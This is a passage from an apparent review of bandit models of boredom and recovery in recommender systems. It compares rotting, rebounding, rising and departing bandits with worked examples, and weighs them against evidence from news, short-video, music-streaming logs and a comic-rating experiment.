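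The model can still approximate a temporary dip in preference as long as the user has no time to recover. But a greedy feed can create breaks by switching between topics. In the three-topic example, the feed mixed cooking with football as soon as their values were equal, so the user got a break from each topic while seeing the other. If a one-minute gap can slow the decline in enjoyment of a favourite song, the approximation may fail within a single sitting.

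No fixed length of break distinguishes a temporary drop in preference from a lasting loss. A week was enough for preference to recover for macaroni, but three weeks were not enough for a song, and the tenth item on the habituation list allows for effects that last hours, days or weeks. Any claim that a user has lost a preference should therefore include the length of the break.

### A song, a plot twist and a reflex

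A listener might overplay a song for a week, be unable to stand it by Sunday and love it again a year later. The rotting model rules out such a temporary dip. The experiments make this kind of recovery plausible, but three weeks is far short of a year. A recommender that relied on the model might also miss the recovery, because the greedy policy would stop playing the song once its value fell below that of the alternatives, and the log would contain no later plays to reveal the change. An analyst could treat the song a year later as a new arm, but any recovery could be explained away like that.

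Songs that people never tire of are less of a problem for the model. The World Economic Forum (2018) describes a survey of 204 people, who estimated that they had heard their favourite song more than 300 times on average. About 86% played it daily or a few times a week, according to *Listening to the same songs on a loop* (University of Michigan Survey Research Center, 2018). This is consistent with the model, because a rotting list may stay level for 300 pulls. The survey is also weak evidence about songs in general, because people do not name as their favourite a song that they have come to hate.

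A plot twist suits the model much better. The first viewing uses up the surprise, and a break doesn't restore it unless the viewer forgets the twist. A film's rewards over four viewings might be 9, 4, 4, 4. Even here the arm may not be strictly rested, because a friend or a review can give away the ending before the system has shown the film. Sguerra and colleagues take the existence of the word "spoiler" as a hint that surprise matters more in films and books than in music. Some people enjoy a second viewing more because they can see how the director laid the clues. If the arm is "thrillers" rather than one film, each new thriller brings a new twist, so the value need not fall. The model fits best when the arm is a single film, but a recommender has little reason to show the same film twice.

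The last case is a feed that someone opens by reflex and no longer enjoys. *Beyond physical isolation* describes habitual checking as automatic behaviour set off by cues such as silence, boredom or a notification sound, and distinguishes it from problematic use, which involves loss of control and disruption to sleep, work or relationships. Whether the arm rots depends on what counts as reward, since visits can hold steady while enjoyment falls. Visits might also drop suddenly if the person loses those cues by changing phones or moving house, whereas a new phone should make no difference in the rotting model.

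In the table below, "contradicts" means that the model rules the feature out, and "misses" means that it contains nothing to represent the feature.

| Feature | The rotting arm | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Response falls with repetition and levels off | Captures | Values may fall, then stay level |
| People tire at different speeds | Captures | Each person can have a separate list |
| Lasting loss caused by exposure | Captures | Lost value never returns |
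| Spontaneous recovery | Contradicts | A break changes nothing |
| Faster decline when repetition is more frequent | Contradicts | Only the number of pulls counts |
| Tiredness spreads to similar items | Contradicts, unless one arm covers them all | Pulling one arm leaves the others unchanged |
| Dishabituation | Contradicts | Other items cannot revive an arm |
| Early rise from sensitisation or mere exposure | Contradicts | A pull never raises value |
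| Effects of attention, memory and setting | Misses | All pulls of an arm count alike |
| Habitual use without enjoyment | Misses | Each arm has a single reward |

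## Models in which value recovers, rises or the user leaves

A rotting arm cannot regain value, so a rotting bandit cannot describe a listener who comes to enjoy an overplayed song again. Some other models let an arm's value recover during a break, some let repetition raise it, and a third group keeps the values fixed but lets the user leave. These differences affect the best policy as well as the predictions.

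### Tiredness that fades

In the rebounding bandit of Liu and colleagues, each arm has a satiation level $s_t$ that rises when the system shows the arm and fades when it doesn't:

$$s_t=\gamma\,(s_{t-1}+u_{t-1}),\qquad \text{reward}_t=b-\lambda s_t .$$

Here $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the system pulled the arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The base reward $b$ is the reward from an arm with no satiation, $\lambda$ sets how much satiation lowers the reward, and the retention factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next round. The full model also adds random noise to satiation.

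With $b=10$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=4$, showing one arm repeatedly gives rewards of 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, approaching 6 with further showings. After a long run, one round of rest raises the next reward to about 8, two rounds to 9 and three to 9.5. Each additional showing or round of rest therefore changes the reward by less than the one before.

Now take two identical arms with these values and six showings to fill:

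| Order | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | A: 10 | B: 10 | A: 9 | B: 9 | A: 8.75 | B: 8.75 | 55.5 |
| Blocked | A: 10 | A: 8 | A: 7 | B: 10 | B: 8 | B: 7 | 50 |

The rested rotting model would score the two orders equally, but in the rebounding model alternating earns 11% more.

The difference comes from the spacing of repeats. Each showing lowers the reward from a showing of the same arm $d$ rounds later by $\lambda\gamma^{d}$. With the numbers above, the reduction is 2 points for showings in adjacent rounds, 1 for showings two rounds apart and 0.25 for showings four rounds apart. The alternating order has four same-arm pairs two rounds apart and two pairs four rounds apart, so it loses 4.5 points in all. The blocked order has four adjacent pairs and two pairs two rounds apart, so it loses 10. Subtracting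 these losses from 60, the total for six fresh rewards, gives the totals in the table.

The same sum explains why the greedy policy is still optimal when all arms are identical. The fresh rewards add up to the same amount whatever the schedule, so the planner only has to keep repeats far apart. The greedy policy picks the least tired arm, which is the one that has rested longest, so it cycles through the arms in a fixed order. Liu and colleagues prove that no other schedule does better at any horizon. A platform can follow this schedule without knowing $b$, $\gamma$ or $\lambda$.

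### When waiting pays

When the arms differ, the greedy policy can be suboptimal. Liu and colleagues show this with a two-arm example that holds for any horizon longer than two. For three rounds, let A be worth 10 when fresh and B 10.75, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$ for both. The greedy policy shows B twice, for 10.75 and 10.25, and then either arm for 10, a total of 31. Showing B, then A, then B again yields 10.75, 10 and 10.5, a total of 31.25, because B partly recovers while A is shown.

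The loss in that family of examples is $\gamma_B-\gamma_B^{T-1}$, which stays below one point however long the horizon, but other cases are much worse. Suppose a viewer's favourite topic has the values used earlier ($b=10$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda=4$) and the only alternative is a filler topic that is always worth 5. The favourite never falls below 6, so the greedy policy never shows the filler, and its average reward sinks towards 6. If the feed alternates the two, the favourite settles at about 8.67 and the average reward at about 6.83. The greedy policy therefore loses about 0.83 per round, and its regret grows in proportion to the horizon. In the rotting model, a greedy policy can't lose reward this way if the system knows the values.

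Finding the best schedule takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest planning a limited number of rounds at a time. In their test with five arms and 30 rounds, finding the best full schedule took 1,610 seconds. Planning in windows of up to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and gave a similar total reward.

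Liu and colleagues' algorithm learns how quickly a user tires of each arm by showing it many times in a row. This exploration phase takes roughly $T^{2/3}$ showings over a horizon of $T$. With a horizon of 1,000 showings and five arms, the algorithm would show each arm about 20 times in a row, causing the boredom it is meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues chose consecutive showings because unevenly spaced ones make the estimates much harder to analyse, and they list a more adaptive method as future work.

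Under this model, showing nothing can also be the best choice. Liu and colleagues allow negative rewards and suggest treating "no recommendation" as an arm that is always worth 0. Suppose the only available topic is worth 1 when fresh, again with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=4$. Showing it in every round soon brings rewards close to −3. The best regular schedule shows it every fourth round and leaves the other three empty. A platform that records only clicks would never find this, because a click count can't fall below zero and an ignored video therefore looks no worse than an empty slot.

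### Delays, runs and related items

The rebounding model tracks satiation through every showing and every rest. Several other models use less of this history. In *Recharging Bandits*, by Nicole Immorlica and Robert Kleinberg, the expected reward depends only on how long ago the system last played the arm. It rises with that delay, but by smaller and smaller steps. Under this assumption, the greedy policy earns at least half of the best possible total.

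Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, drop the requirement that the steps get smaller and use newsfeeds as their main example. They first solve an idealised version of the problem that ignores clashes between arms. The solution gives each arm in use, with at most one exception, a "critical delay" and shows the arm exactly once per delay. Real schedules have clashes, because an artist due every second round and another due every third will sometimes be due together. Their algorithm, which is built from these delays, still achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best long-run average payoff when the feed shows one item at a time.

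In *Recovering Bandits*, Pike-Burke and Grünewälder (2019) let an item's reward rise or fall with the time since it was last shown. Someone who has just bought a television has no use for another until the first wears out, but a viewer partway through a series may lose interest if the next episode takes too long to appear. Planning ahead can increase the total reward. In their example, two arms are both worth 5 now, but one would double in value after a round of rest, so showing the other first earns 15 over two rounds instead of 10.

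In all these models, value depends only on the delay since the last play, so the second play in a row and the tenth have the same value because the delay is one round in both cases. Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2022), in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, therefore track the length of the current run if the system is showing the arm and the length of the absence if it isn't. Reward can fall throughout a run and change in almost any way during an absence, including rising and falling with the seasons.

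That freedom means a greedy policy can perform badly. In one of their examples, one arm gives a reward of 1 after at least one round of rest but only a small reward $\epsilon$ if the system repeats it immediately, while the other arm always gives 0. The greedy policy always chooses the first arm because $\epsilon$ is greater than 0. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 100 rounds, it earns 1.99, while alternating between the arms earns 50.

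The weakness of a last-switch model is that a single break erases the run before it. A listener who has heard a song ten times in a row and then one other song is in the same state as one who has heard it once and then one other song. In the rebounding model with $\gamma=0.5$, the first listener has about twice as much satiation left as the second.

In *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions*, Foussoul, Goyal and colleagues (2023) study the case where a longer absence never lowers an arm's value. They build schedules from runs and rests, such as three songs by one artist followed by none for the next 20. They can guarantee almost the same 63% as in the simpler recharging model, so allowing for boredom within a run barely weakens the guarantee.

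Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018) reach a similar recommendation in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, a user who is bored with one recommendation strategy regains interest after enough time, and the reward is a linear function of the recent history of actions. They show that alternating at the right frequency can beat both a fixed choice and a greedy one. The models of Clerici and colleagues and of Ann and colleagues, discussed earlier for their spillover between songs, also allow recovery when memory is limited, because old plays eventually drop out of the memory. In some tests with click-like rewards, Ann and colleagues used a memory of only five rounds.

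Health researchers face the same problem with motivational messages. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, give each message a state that moves one way when an app sends it and can move back when the app doesn't. Satiation in the rebounding model, without its noise, is a special case. The main difference is that Mintz and colleagues assume the system already knows how the state moves, while Liu and colleagues estimate it. In a simulation built with data from a physical activity trial, Mintz and colleagues' algorithm raised walking by about 1,000 steps a day compared with other algorithms. The simulated people habituated and recovered exactly as the model assumes, so the result shows what the method could gain if the model is right but is little evidence that the model is right.

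As Liu and colleagues point out, its regret guarantee compares each choice with the best immediate reward available at that moment. So an algorithm can score well on that measure and still miss rewards it could have had by waiting.

An algorithm may also give up on a message too soon. A 2025 extension, *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues), addresses this by setting a minimum probability of sending each message, so that researchers can measure each message's effect across the whole trial. The minimum didn't significantly raise regret on data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder. A music service could use the same method to check whether a listener has recovered from an overplayed song.

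So far, apart from the models with song features, tiredness has stayed within one arm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model: a diner sick of one pizzeria will probably avoid the next one too. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, replace the separate satiation levels with a hidden state that all items share:

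$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad r_t=u_t^{\top}Cx_t+z_t .$$

The vector $u_t$ describes the recommended item, $x_t$ is the user's hidden state, and $w_t$ and $z_t$ are noise. The matrix $B$ sets how an item changes the state, $A$ sets how the state carries over to the next round, and $C$ sets how the state affects the response to each kind of item. A pasta video can therefore make the user tired of cooking in general, which lowers the value of a bread video. This spillover makes finding the best schedule NP-hard, even for a planner who knows all three matrices.

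Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, show that a much simpler schedule, which repeats one block of recommendations, can come close to the best one. This works because the effect of old recommendations fades geometrically. The loss per round shrinks as the block gets longer, if the planner also accounts for enough of the past. Their algorithm revises the block as it learns, which reduces regret from the order of $T^{2/3}$ to about $\sqrt{T}$. At a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a drop from 10,000 to 1,000. But both papers measure regret against the best schedule fixed in advance, which can't respond to a user's bad day or sudden change of mood.

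All of these models measure time in rounds, and a round is usually one recommendation. Unless the modeller adds empty rounds, a night between two videos counts the same as a second between two swipes. This could distort any estimate of how quickly users recover if they open the feed at irregular hours.

### Tastes that grow

In a rising bandit, each pull leaves an arm's expected reward the same or higher, which is the reverse of the rotting assumption. This could describe the first few listens to an unfamiliar piece of music, or language lessons that become more enjoyable as the learner improves.

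Suppose comedy is always worth 5 to a viewer, while opera is worth 1 the first time, 2 the second and so on up to 10, where it stays. After six showings, comedy has earned 30 and opera 21. After nine, both have earned 45. After 20, comedy has earned 100 and opera 155. The greedy policy never shows opera. The right choice also depends on how long the viewer will stay, which a platform can ignore when arms rot.

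The best plan in a rising bandit is to show only the arm that would earn the most if shown every time. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, take this result from Heidari and colleagues. When an arm's rewards never fall, its average reward over $n$ pulls can't fall as $n$ grows. A plan that divides its pulls among arms therefore gets an average from each arm no higher than that arm would give over the whole horizon, so its total can't exceed what the best arm would earn alone.

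Choosing that arm without knowing the future is much harder. Two feeds can look identical for a number of showings proportional to the horizon $T$, after which an arm keeps improving in one and levels off in the other. An algorithm that keeps showing the arm loses heavily if it levels off, and an algorithm that gives up on it loses heavily if it keeps improving. Fiandri and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a two-arm problem with regret of at least $T/64$, rounded down, even without noise and even if the improvements get smaller with each pull. The average loss per showing therefore need not shrink, however long the system learns. They prove better guarantees for arms that level off quickly enough.

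People's liking often rises at first and falls later, as it did for the orchestral excerpts in the earlier experiment. Such an arm is neither rising nor rotting, and a platform that kept recommending the piece because liking rose early on would eventually overplay it.

### Users who leave

In the models so far, the user stays to the end of the horizon whatever the system shows. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) lets the user quit. A user who clicks always stays for another recommendation, but one who doesn't click leaves for good with some probability, which can depend on the item.

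If all users share the same tastes, the best policy shows one arm throughout, but it need not be the arm with the most clicks per showing. With click probability $P$ and departure probability $\Lambda$ after a missed click, each showing ends the visit with probability $(1-P)\Lambda$. The expected number of clicks per user is therefore

$$\frac{P}{(1-P)\,\Lambda}.$$

An arm that gets a click 60% of the time but loses half of the users who don't click brings an average of 3 clicks per user before the user leaves, while an arm with a 50% click rate that loses a fifth of the users who don't click brings 5. A policy that maximizes the probability of the next click selects the first arm.

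Users usually differ, and the system has to guess what each one likes. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, study a stricter version in which every user leaves after one dislike. In their example, half the users like the first category 95% of the time and the second 79% of the time. The other half like the first 10% of the time and the second 81%. A system that always picks the category the user is most likely to like next will show only the second, and will get an average of 4.01 likes per user. Showing only the first gets about 9.6.

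The average is higher because the half of users who like the first category give about 19 likes each. The other half give about 0.1 each, and nearly half of all users leave after one recommendation. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average number of likes "social welfare", and by that standard the policy is optimal. Someone who cared how many users had a decent visit would probably choose the second category.

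Neither paper includes boredom, since repetition doesn't change the chance of a click. If the rested rotting model is extended so that users can leave, the greedy policy is still optimal when all users are alike and leave at the first video they don't finish. The chance that a user finishes the first $t$ videos is the product of $t$ values, and the greedy policy always collects the $t$ largest. So the risk of losing users doesn't by itself justify holding back good content. The greedy policy can be suboptimal when users forgive some failures more readily than others, when their tastes are uncertain, or when rest restores value.

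### Rotate, space out, persist or stop

The models give a platform conflicting instructions:

| Model | What changes | What the platform should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rotting | An arm loses value with each showing and never regains it | Show the best remaining arm and don't wait for others to recover |
| Rebounding | An arm loses value when shown and regains it with rest | Rotate similar arms, and rest a favourite while it is still the best |
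| Recharging | Value rises with time since the last showing | Space out each arm at its own interval |
| Recovering | Value rises or falls with time since the last showing | Learn when to bring each arm back |
| Last-switch-dependent | Value falls during a run and can change during an absence | Show an arm in short runs with rests between them |
| Habituation and recovery | Each message has a state that use and rest can change | Vary messages and bring old ones back |
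| Boredom | Value depends on the recent history of recommendations | Alternate at the right frequency |
| Latent dynamics | Each item can change the value of related items | Repeat a well-designed mixture |
| Rising | An arm gains value with each showing | Persist with one arm if the user will stay long enough |
| Departing | The user may quit after a disappointment | Weigh the next click against the chance of losing the user |

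A short log is often not enough to tell which model fits a viewer. Suppose a viewer finishes one opera video and skips the next. Under a rotting model, opera has probably lost value for good, while under a rebounding model it probably needs a rest. Under a rising model, its value can't have fallen, so the skip was chance. Under a departing model, the viewer may dislike opera, and another attempt could make them leave. To tell these models apart, a platform has to try some options it would otherwise avoid, such as a long run of one kind of content, a long break from it, or a return to it after the viewer seemed to have lost interest.

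### When rotting is close enough

If satiation never faded ($\gamma=1$), a rebounding arm would be a rotting arm whose reward fell by $\lambda$ each time it was shown. The rotting model should therefore work well when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the horizon is short. For the same two identical arms, with $b=10$ but now $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=1$, alternating earns 54.16 over six showings and the blocked order earns 54.08. The rotting model predicts 54 for both, an error of less than 0.3%.

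The error grows with the horizon. At a retention factor of 0.99, about 63% of the tiredness from the first showing has gone after 100 rounds. To keep that share below 10%, the factor would have to be about 0.999. The error depends on how many showings fit into the time it takes to recover, so the same user could look like a rotting arm over an evening and a rebounding one over a month.

A rotting model can also recommend a good schedule when its forecast is wrong. In the first example, someone who studied only unbroken runs would record rewards of 10, 8 and 7 for each arm, which is a valid rotting list. The greedy policy for two such lists alternates between the arms if it always breaks ties in the same order. The model predicts a total of 50 for this schedule, but the schedule earns 55.5, the best possible total. The same mistake leads to a worse schedule with the favourite and the filler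 topic. The favourite's list never drops below 6, so the rotting model recommends showing it forever and misses the gain from resting it.

The song experiments described earlier make it harder to choose between the two models. In one experiment, a one-minute gap nearly stopped the decline, while in another, three weeks brought little recovery. The experiments differed in other ways, but a rebounding arm with a single retention factor is unlikely to fit both, because tiredness that mostly fades in a minute would be gone within an hour. Repetition may cause one kind of tiredness that fades quickly and another that lingers. The rotting model could then describe the lingering kind over a few days, as long as something else accounted for changes from one play to the next.

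## What logs and experiments show about repeated exposure

Laboratory studies of songs and snacks usually involve a few dozen people. Platforms have records of millions of people repeatedly encountering the same headlines, songs and topics, which should be better for testing the rotting model. In these logs, people usually click less on what they have already seen, but it is much harder to tell whether boredom is the cause and whether interest comes back.

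### The same headline again

In *User Fatigue in Online News Recommendation*, Ma, Liu and Shen (2016) studied Bing Now, a row of 15 news headlines on the home page of Microsoft's search engine. They sampled a million desktop users from four weeks of logs. Users saw many repeats because the service ranked headlines mainly by overall click rate and replaced only some of them at a time. Users who came back within two hours saw, on average, 11 of the same 15 headlines.

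The click rate fell quickly as the number of earlier views rose, which is the rotting model's basic prediction. The pattern held for men and women, for every age group and in all five news categories that Ma and colleagues compared. The fall was steepest among the users who clicked most often, but they also started from a much higher click rate, so the same percentage loss would look steeper for them.

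Some of the fall in clicks could be restless decay, so Ma and colleagues compared headlines of the same age. Users clicked less on headlines they had seen more often, and the click rate fell at almost the same pace in every age band. This suggests that repeated views lower the click rate even when the age of the news is held constant.

Perhaps not every view should count as a pull. When Ma and colleagues counted only views in the past three or ten minutes, the click rate rose over the first few repeats before it fell. Most people open the page to search, so they may not notice a headline until it has appeared several times. Position also mattered, because users could see only the first eight headlines without scrolling. Heavy and medium users were more likely to click a headline in first place if it had been in fifteenth place the time before than if it had been in first, probably because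 many of them hadn't seen it in fifteenth. Light users showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because a second prominent showing caught their attention.

Engineers at Yahoo had faced the same problem on a page with hundreds of millions of visits a day. *Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes a panel with four slots, filled from a pool of about 16 articles. An article's click rate fell while it stayed in the top slot, which they attribute to people seeing it more than once. But many clicks came after a user's first page view, so dropping each article after one view would lose readers who had overlooked it. Instead, they tracked the decay in each article's click rate and stopped showing the article to a user 60 minutes after that user first saw it.

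A later model of Yahoo's front page, in *Spatio-Temporal Models for Estimating Click-through Rate* (2009), starts with the click rate on a first view and adjusts it exponentially for the user's repeat exposure. In its simplest form, with $p$ as the first-view rate and $n$ as the number of earlier views, the adjustment would be

$$\text{click rate}=p\,e^{-\beta n}.$$

With $\beta=0.2$, a headline with an initial click rate of 5% drops to 4.1% after one view and 3.4% after two. The headline is a rested rotting arm whose click rate falls by the same percentage with every view. If the formula also included the time since the last view, the click rate could recover.

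### Falling click rates without boredom

A click rate can decline even when nobody's interest changes. Suppose half of a site's readers have a 50% chance of clicking a certain headline each time they see it, and the other half have a 10% chance. The site stops showing the headline to anyone who clicks it. The first showing gets clicks from 30% of readers, the second from 24% of those who remain, the third from 19% and the fourth from 16%. The rate falls because the more interested readers tend to click and drop out sooner, but a rotting arm could produce the same figures.

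If the site keeps showing the headline to people who have clicked it, its click rate may fall because they have already read the article, even though they might still want to read another on the same subject. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated click rates without the repeat views of people who had clicked. This removes the problem but brings back the one in the example, because the remaining readers are the less interested ones.

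Selection can also make repetition look beneficial. On Bing Now, a heavy user who had clicked a headline five times in a row was ten times as likely to click it again as one who had clicked it once. The five-time clickers presumably cared more about the story. Each headline also led to a page of search results, so an arm's content was changing even though its headline stayed the same. Someone following news of a missing airliner, for example, could click the same headline again and find new articles.

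Combining data from different kinds of users can reverse a result. Among all Bing Now users, those who had already clicked a headline were more likely than average to click it again, but among heavy users and medium users analyzed separately, they were less likely than average. One probable reason is that frequent clickers are overrepresented among people who have clicked any given headline.

The recommender's own choices also make click logs harder to interpret. At Yahoo, the top slot received far more clicks than the others, so moving an article down the page would lower its click rate even if readers liked it as much as before. Agarwal and colleagues found that models trained on clicks from the human editors' selections performed poorly at choosing articles. They set aside some traffic for showing articles in rotation, regardless of popularity.

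This rotation removes the bias from the system's choices, but it doesn't separate the effect of repeated exposure from that of the article's ageing. Click rates from randomised traffic in *Online Components* (Agarwal and Chen, 2010) still show short article lifetimes and strong time-of-day effects. To isolate the effect of repeated exposure, an experimenter would have to randomise how many times each person is shown an article beforehand, then show it to everyone at the same time. The comparison would need to include people who had clicked earlier, since leaving them out would reintroduce the selection problem.

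Personalised feeds also make fatigue hard to measure, because the recommender responds to the same history as the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms that temporarily changed what some users saw. Such a change can alter later recommendations as well as users' tastes. If people watch fewer cooking videos after a month of heavy exposure, they may be tired of cooking, or the feed may be offering fewer or worse cooking videos.

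### From headlines to topics

People seem to tire of a topic more slowly than of a single item. On Bing Now, the click rate also fell as users saw more headlines in the same category, such as sport or politics, but much less steeply than when they saw the same headline repeatedly. Ma and colleagues also trained a system to rank the 15 headlines and scored it by how high it placed the one the user clicked. In a test on the final week of data, adding the user's history with each headline raised the score by 12% over a ranking based on overall click rates. Adding the user's history with each category raised it by only 0.7%.

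A model with one arm per headline would capture most of the decline on Bing Now, while a model with one arm per category would miss most of it. However, item-level arms help little in a feed that rarely repeats an item.

Xie, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-granularity Fatigue in Recommendation*, studied such a feed, the article recommendations in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. They grouped users by the total number of articles they clicked in one category during a session, then tracked the click rate as those clicks accumulated. For comparison, they calculated the rate for neighbouring articles in other categories. The table gives the rates for users with seven and with three such clicks in total:

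| Earlier clicks in the category | Same category, seven in total | Other categories, seven in total | Same category, three in total | Other categories, three in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 32% | 20% |
| 2 | 46% | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| 3 | 43% | 26% | | |
| 4 | 38% | 23% | | |
| 5 | 30% | 19% | | |
| 6 | 16% | 15% | | |

Xie and colleagues conclude that users tire of a category, because its click rate falls faster than the rate for other categories, especially at the end. But among users with seven clicks, the category had lost 26% of its initial click rate after four clicks, and the other categories had lost 27% of theirs. Up to that point, users could have been tiring of the whole feed rather than of that category.

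The sharp drop at the end may largely come from how users were grouped. After two earlier clicks, the rate was 11% for users who made three clicks in total and 46% for users who made seven. Anyone who made exactly three clicks must have stopped after the third, so grouping users by total clicks partly accounts for a low rate near that point. The table is therefore weak evidence that reading about one topic makes people tire of that topic in particular.

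Short-video data point more clearly to topic fatigue. In *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) used records from tens of millions of users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. As users watched more videos in a category, they became less likely to watch the next one long enough to count as an effective view. After many such videos, the effective-view rate was lower than for nearby videos in other categories, so fatigue with the whole feed can't easily explain the difference. Selection might still explain it, because users were not randomly assigned to watch long runs of one category.

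Li and colleagues think that platform categories are too broad to measure fatigue well. Videos about a panda eating bamboo and about renting pandas from abroad can both fall under "pandas", but someone tired of one could still want the other. Their system instead measures similarity between individual videos, which is closer to the models in which tiredness spreads by degrees than to a rotting model with one arm per topic.

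On TikTok, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that users spent much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but that these topics changed often and users liked the change. A greedy feed with rotting arms could produce this pattern by moving to a new topic as each old one lost value. So could a rebounding model, which would also explain old topics becoming attractive again. The study also found that secretly removing a few videos from a recommended sequence quickly made the experience worse. In the rotting model, removing a video never makes the remaining ones less enjoyable, though average enjoyment would fall if the removed videos were among the best.

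Watching short videos may make people want to watch more. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) analysed about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform. It compared users' estimated utility with the time they had already spent watching, and reported a pattern of addictive behaviour distinctive to short video. In economic theories of addiction, past consumption makes further consumption more attractive, which the rotting model rules out. But the study estimated utility from behaviour, so it does not show that people enjoyed the videos more. The result also concerns short-video viewing as a whole, so a user could still tire of cooking videos while becoming more attached to the app.

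### New songs and old favourites

Music is a better test of repeated items, because people often choose to hear the same song many times. Sguerra and colleagues studied new songs using logs from the streaming service Deezer for seven albums released on the same day in November 2021. They kept 125,000 users who had encountered at least one of the 124 tracks 40 times within two months. They counted a play as listening if it lasted at least 30 seconds and as a skip otherwise.

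The chance of listening to a new song rose over the first few exposures and then declined. The fitted curve peaked at about the twelfth exposure. For songs from 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, the chance declined from the start. The rotting model therefore fits the old songs but not the new ones.

The early rise may be small on average. The published curve implies a listening rate of about 79% at the second exposure, a peak less than one percentage point higher, and a fall to about 75% by the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues note that the curve doesn't fully fit the data, so the real rise could be larger. Listeners aged 21 or under started with a lower rate than older groups, and their rate rose and fell more.

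The requirement of 40 exposures excludes anyone who gave up on a song after five. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) includes many of these people in a study of tracks released in August 2022. It groups pairs of users and tracks by total exposures, from 5 to 50, and counts a listen only if the user heard more than 80% of the track. In every group, about 62% of first exposures led to a listen. With further exposures, the rate rose and then fell in the three groups with at least 17 exposures, but fell from the start in the group with 5 to 16.

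Songs that people soon drop look like rotting arms, unlike songs they keep playing. Part of this difference comes from grouping people by how many times they played a song, because those who liked it better on the second hearing were more likely to play it a seventeenth time.

Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, found a similar peak at around ten plays in about 11 million Deezer interactions by 40,600 users. They counted only earlier plays of at least 30 seconds, so skips did not add to the count, unlike in the 2022 study. The rise and fall therefore appears whether or not skips count as pulls.

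Listeners choose many of the plays in music logs themselves, so someone who is sick of a song can stop playing it without leaving a skip. Among the users in *Ex2Vec* who played a song most, the gaps between plays stayed fairly stable at first and then grew longer. An analyst who looked only at the share of skipped plays would miss this sign of declining interest.

Logs also miss the times people hear a song elsewhere. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), another study of Deezer users, points out that someone may know a track from the radio before streaming it. The first play in the log may be the tenth in the listener's life, and an analyst who treats it as the first would fit the wrong part of the curve. The study leaves open whether people tire of a cluster of similar tracks as they do of a single track.

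### What happens after a break

The clearest evidence against the rotting model would be users regaining interest in an item after a break from it. In the Bing Now logs, heavy and medium users still clicked at a very high rate on headlines they had last seen more than 24 hours earlier. Ma and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than recovered interest: a headline still on the page after a day is probably breaking news, and people click it to follow the latest developments. The long gap selects for the biggest stories, so the high click rate is weak evidence about whether a break restores interest.

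The WeChat feed has a similar puzzle within a single session. Users received articles in lists of 11 and could refresh the feed for more. The click rate fell from 30% for the first article to 15% for the eleventh, then rose to 18% for the twelfth and 24% for the thirteenth before falling again. Later refreshes brought similar jumps. A refresh gives the user little rest, and Xie and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the user is eager for more. The jump could also reflect the order of the list, if the system puts the articles it rates highest near the top.

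Even when the content stays the same, as with songs, Sguerra and colleagues note that a long gap between plays may be a sign of boredom or may relieve it. People who are bored with a song wait longer before playing it again, which makes long gaps look harmful, but the wait itself may restore their interest. A log that mixes the two effects could show no relationship between gap length and interest.

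Interest can also return for reasons other than rest. *Before They Were Cool* (2026), a study of how fans react when an artist becomes popular, describes how a film scene or viral clip can remind existing listeners of a faded artist. It cites evidence that people listened more to an artist after attending a concert, and that songs gained repeat plays after entering an hourly chart. In these cases an arm gains value without a pull, which a rested rotting arm can't do. If the increase came after a month's break, a platform might wrongly conclude that the break had caused it.

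### The same comics in a different order

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by deciding what people see and in what order. Liu and colleagues did this in their field test, which used five newspaper comic series as the arms. Every participant read ten comics from each series. One group of 40 people rotated through the series, reading one comic from each at a time, and another group of 38 read all ten from one series before moving to the next. Both groups saw the comics within each series in the same order.

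The result counts against the rotting model as well as against fixed preferences, since neither allows the order to change a series' average rating. The averages differed as follows, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Series | Average rating in rotation minus average in blocks | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Political, liberal | 0.57 | below 0.001 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.025 |
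| Gag | 0.13 | 0.275 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.694 |

For the liberal political comics, the 95% interval ran from 0.30 to 0.84. Higher ratings in rotation are what a rebounding model predicts.

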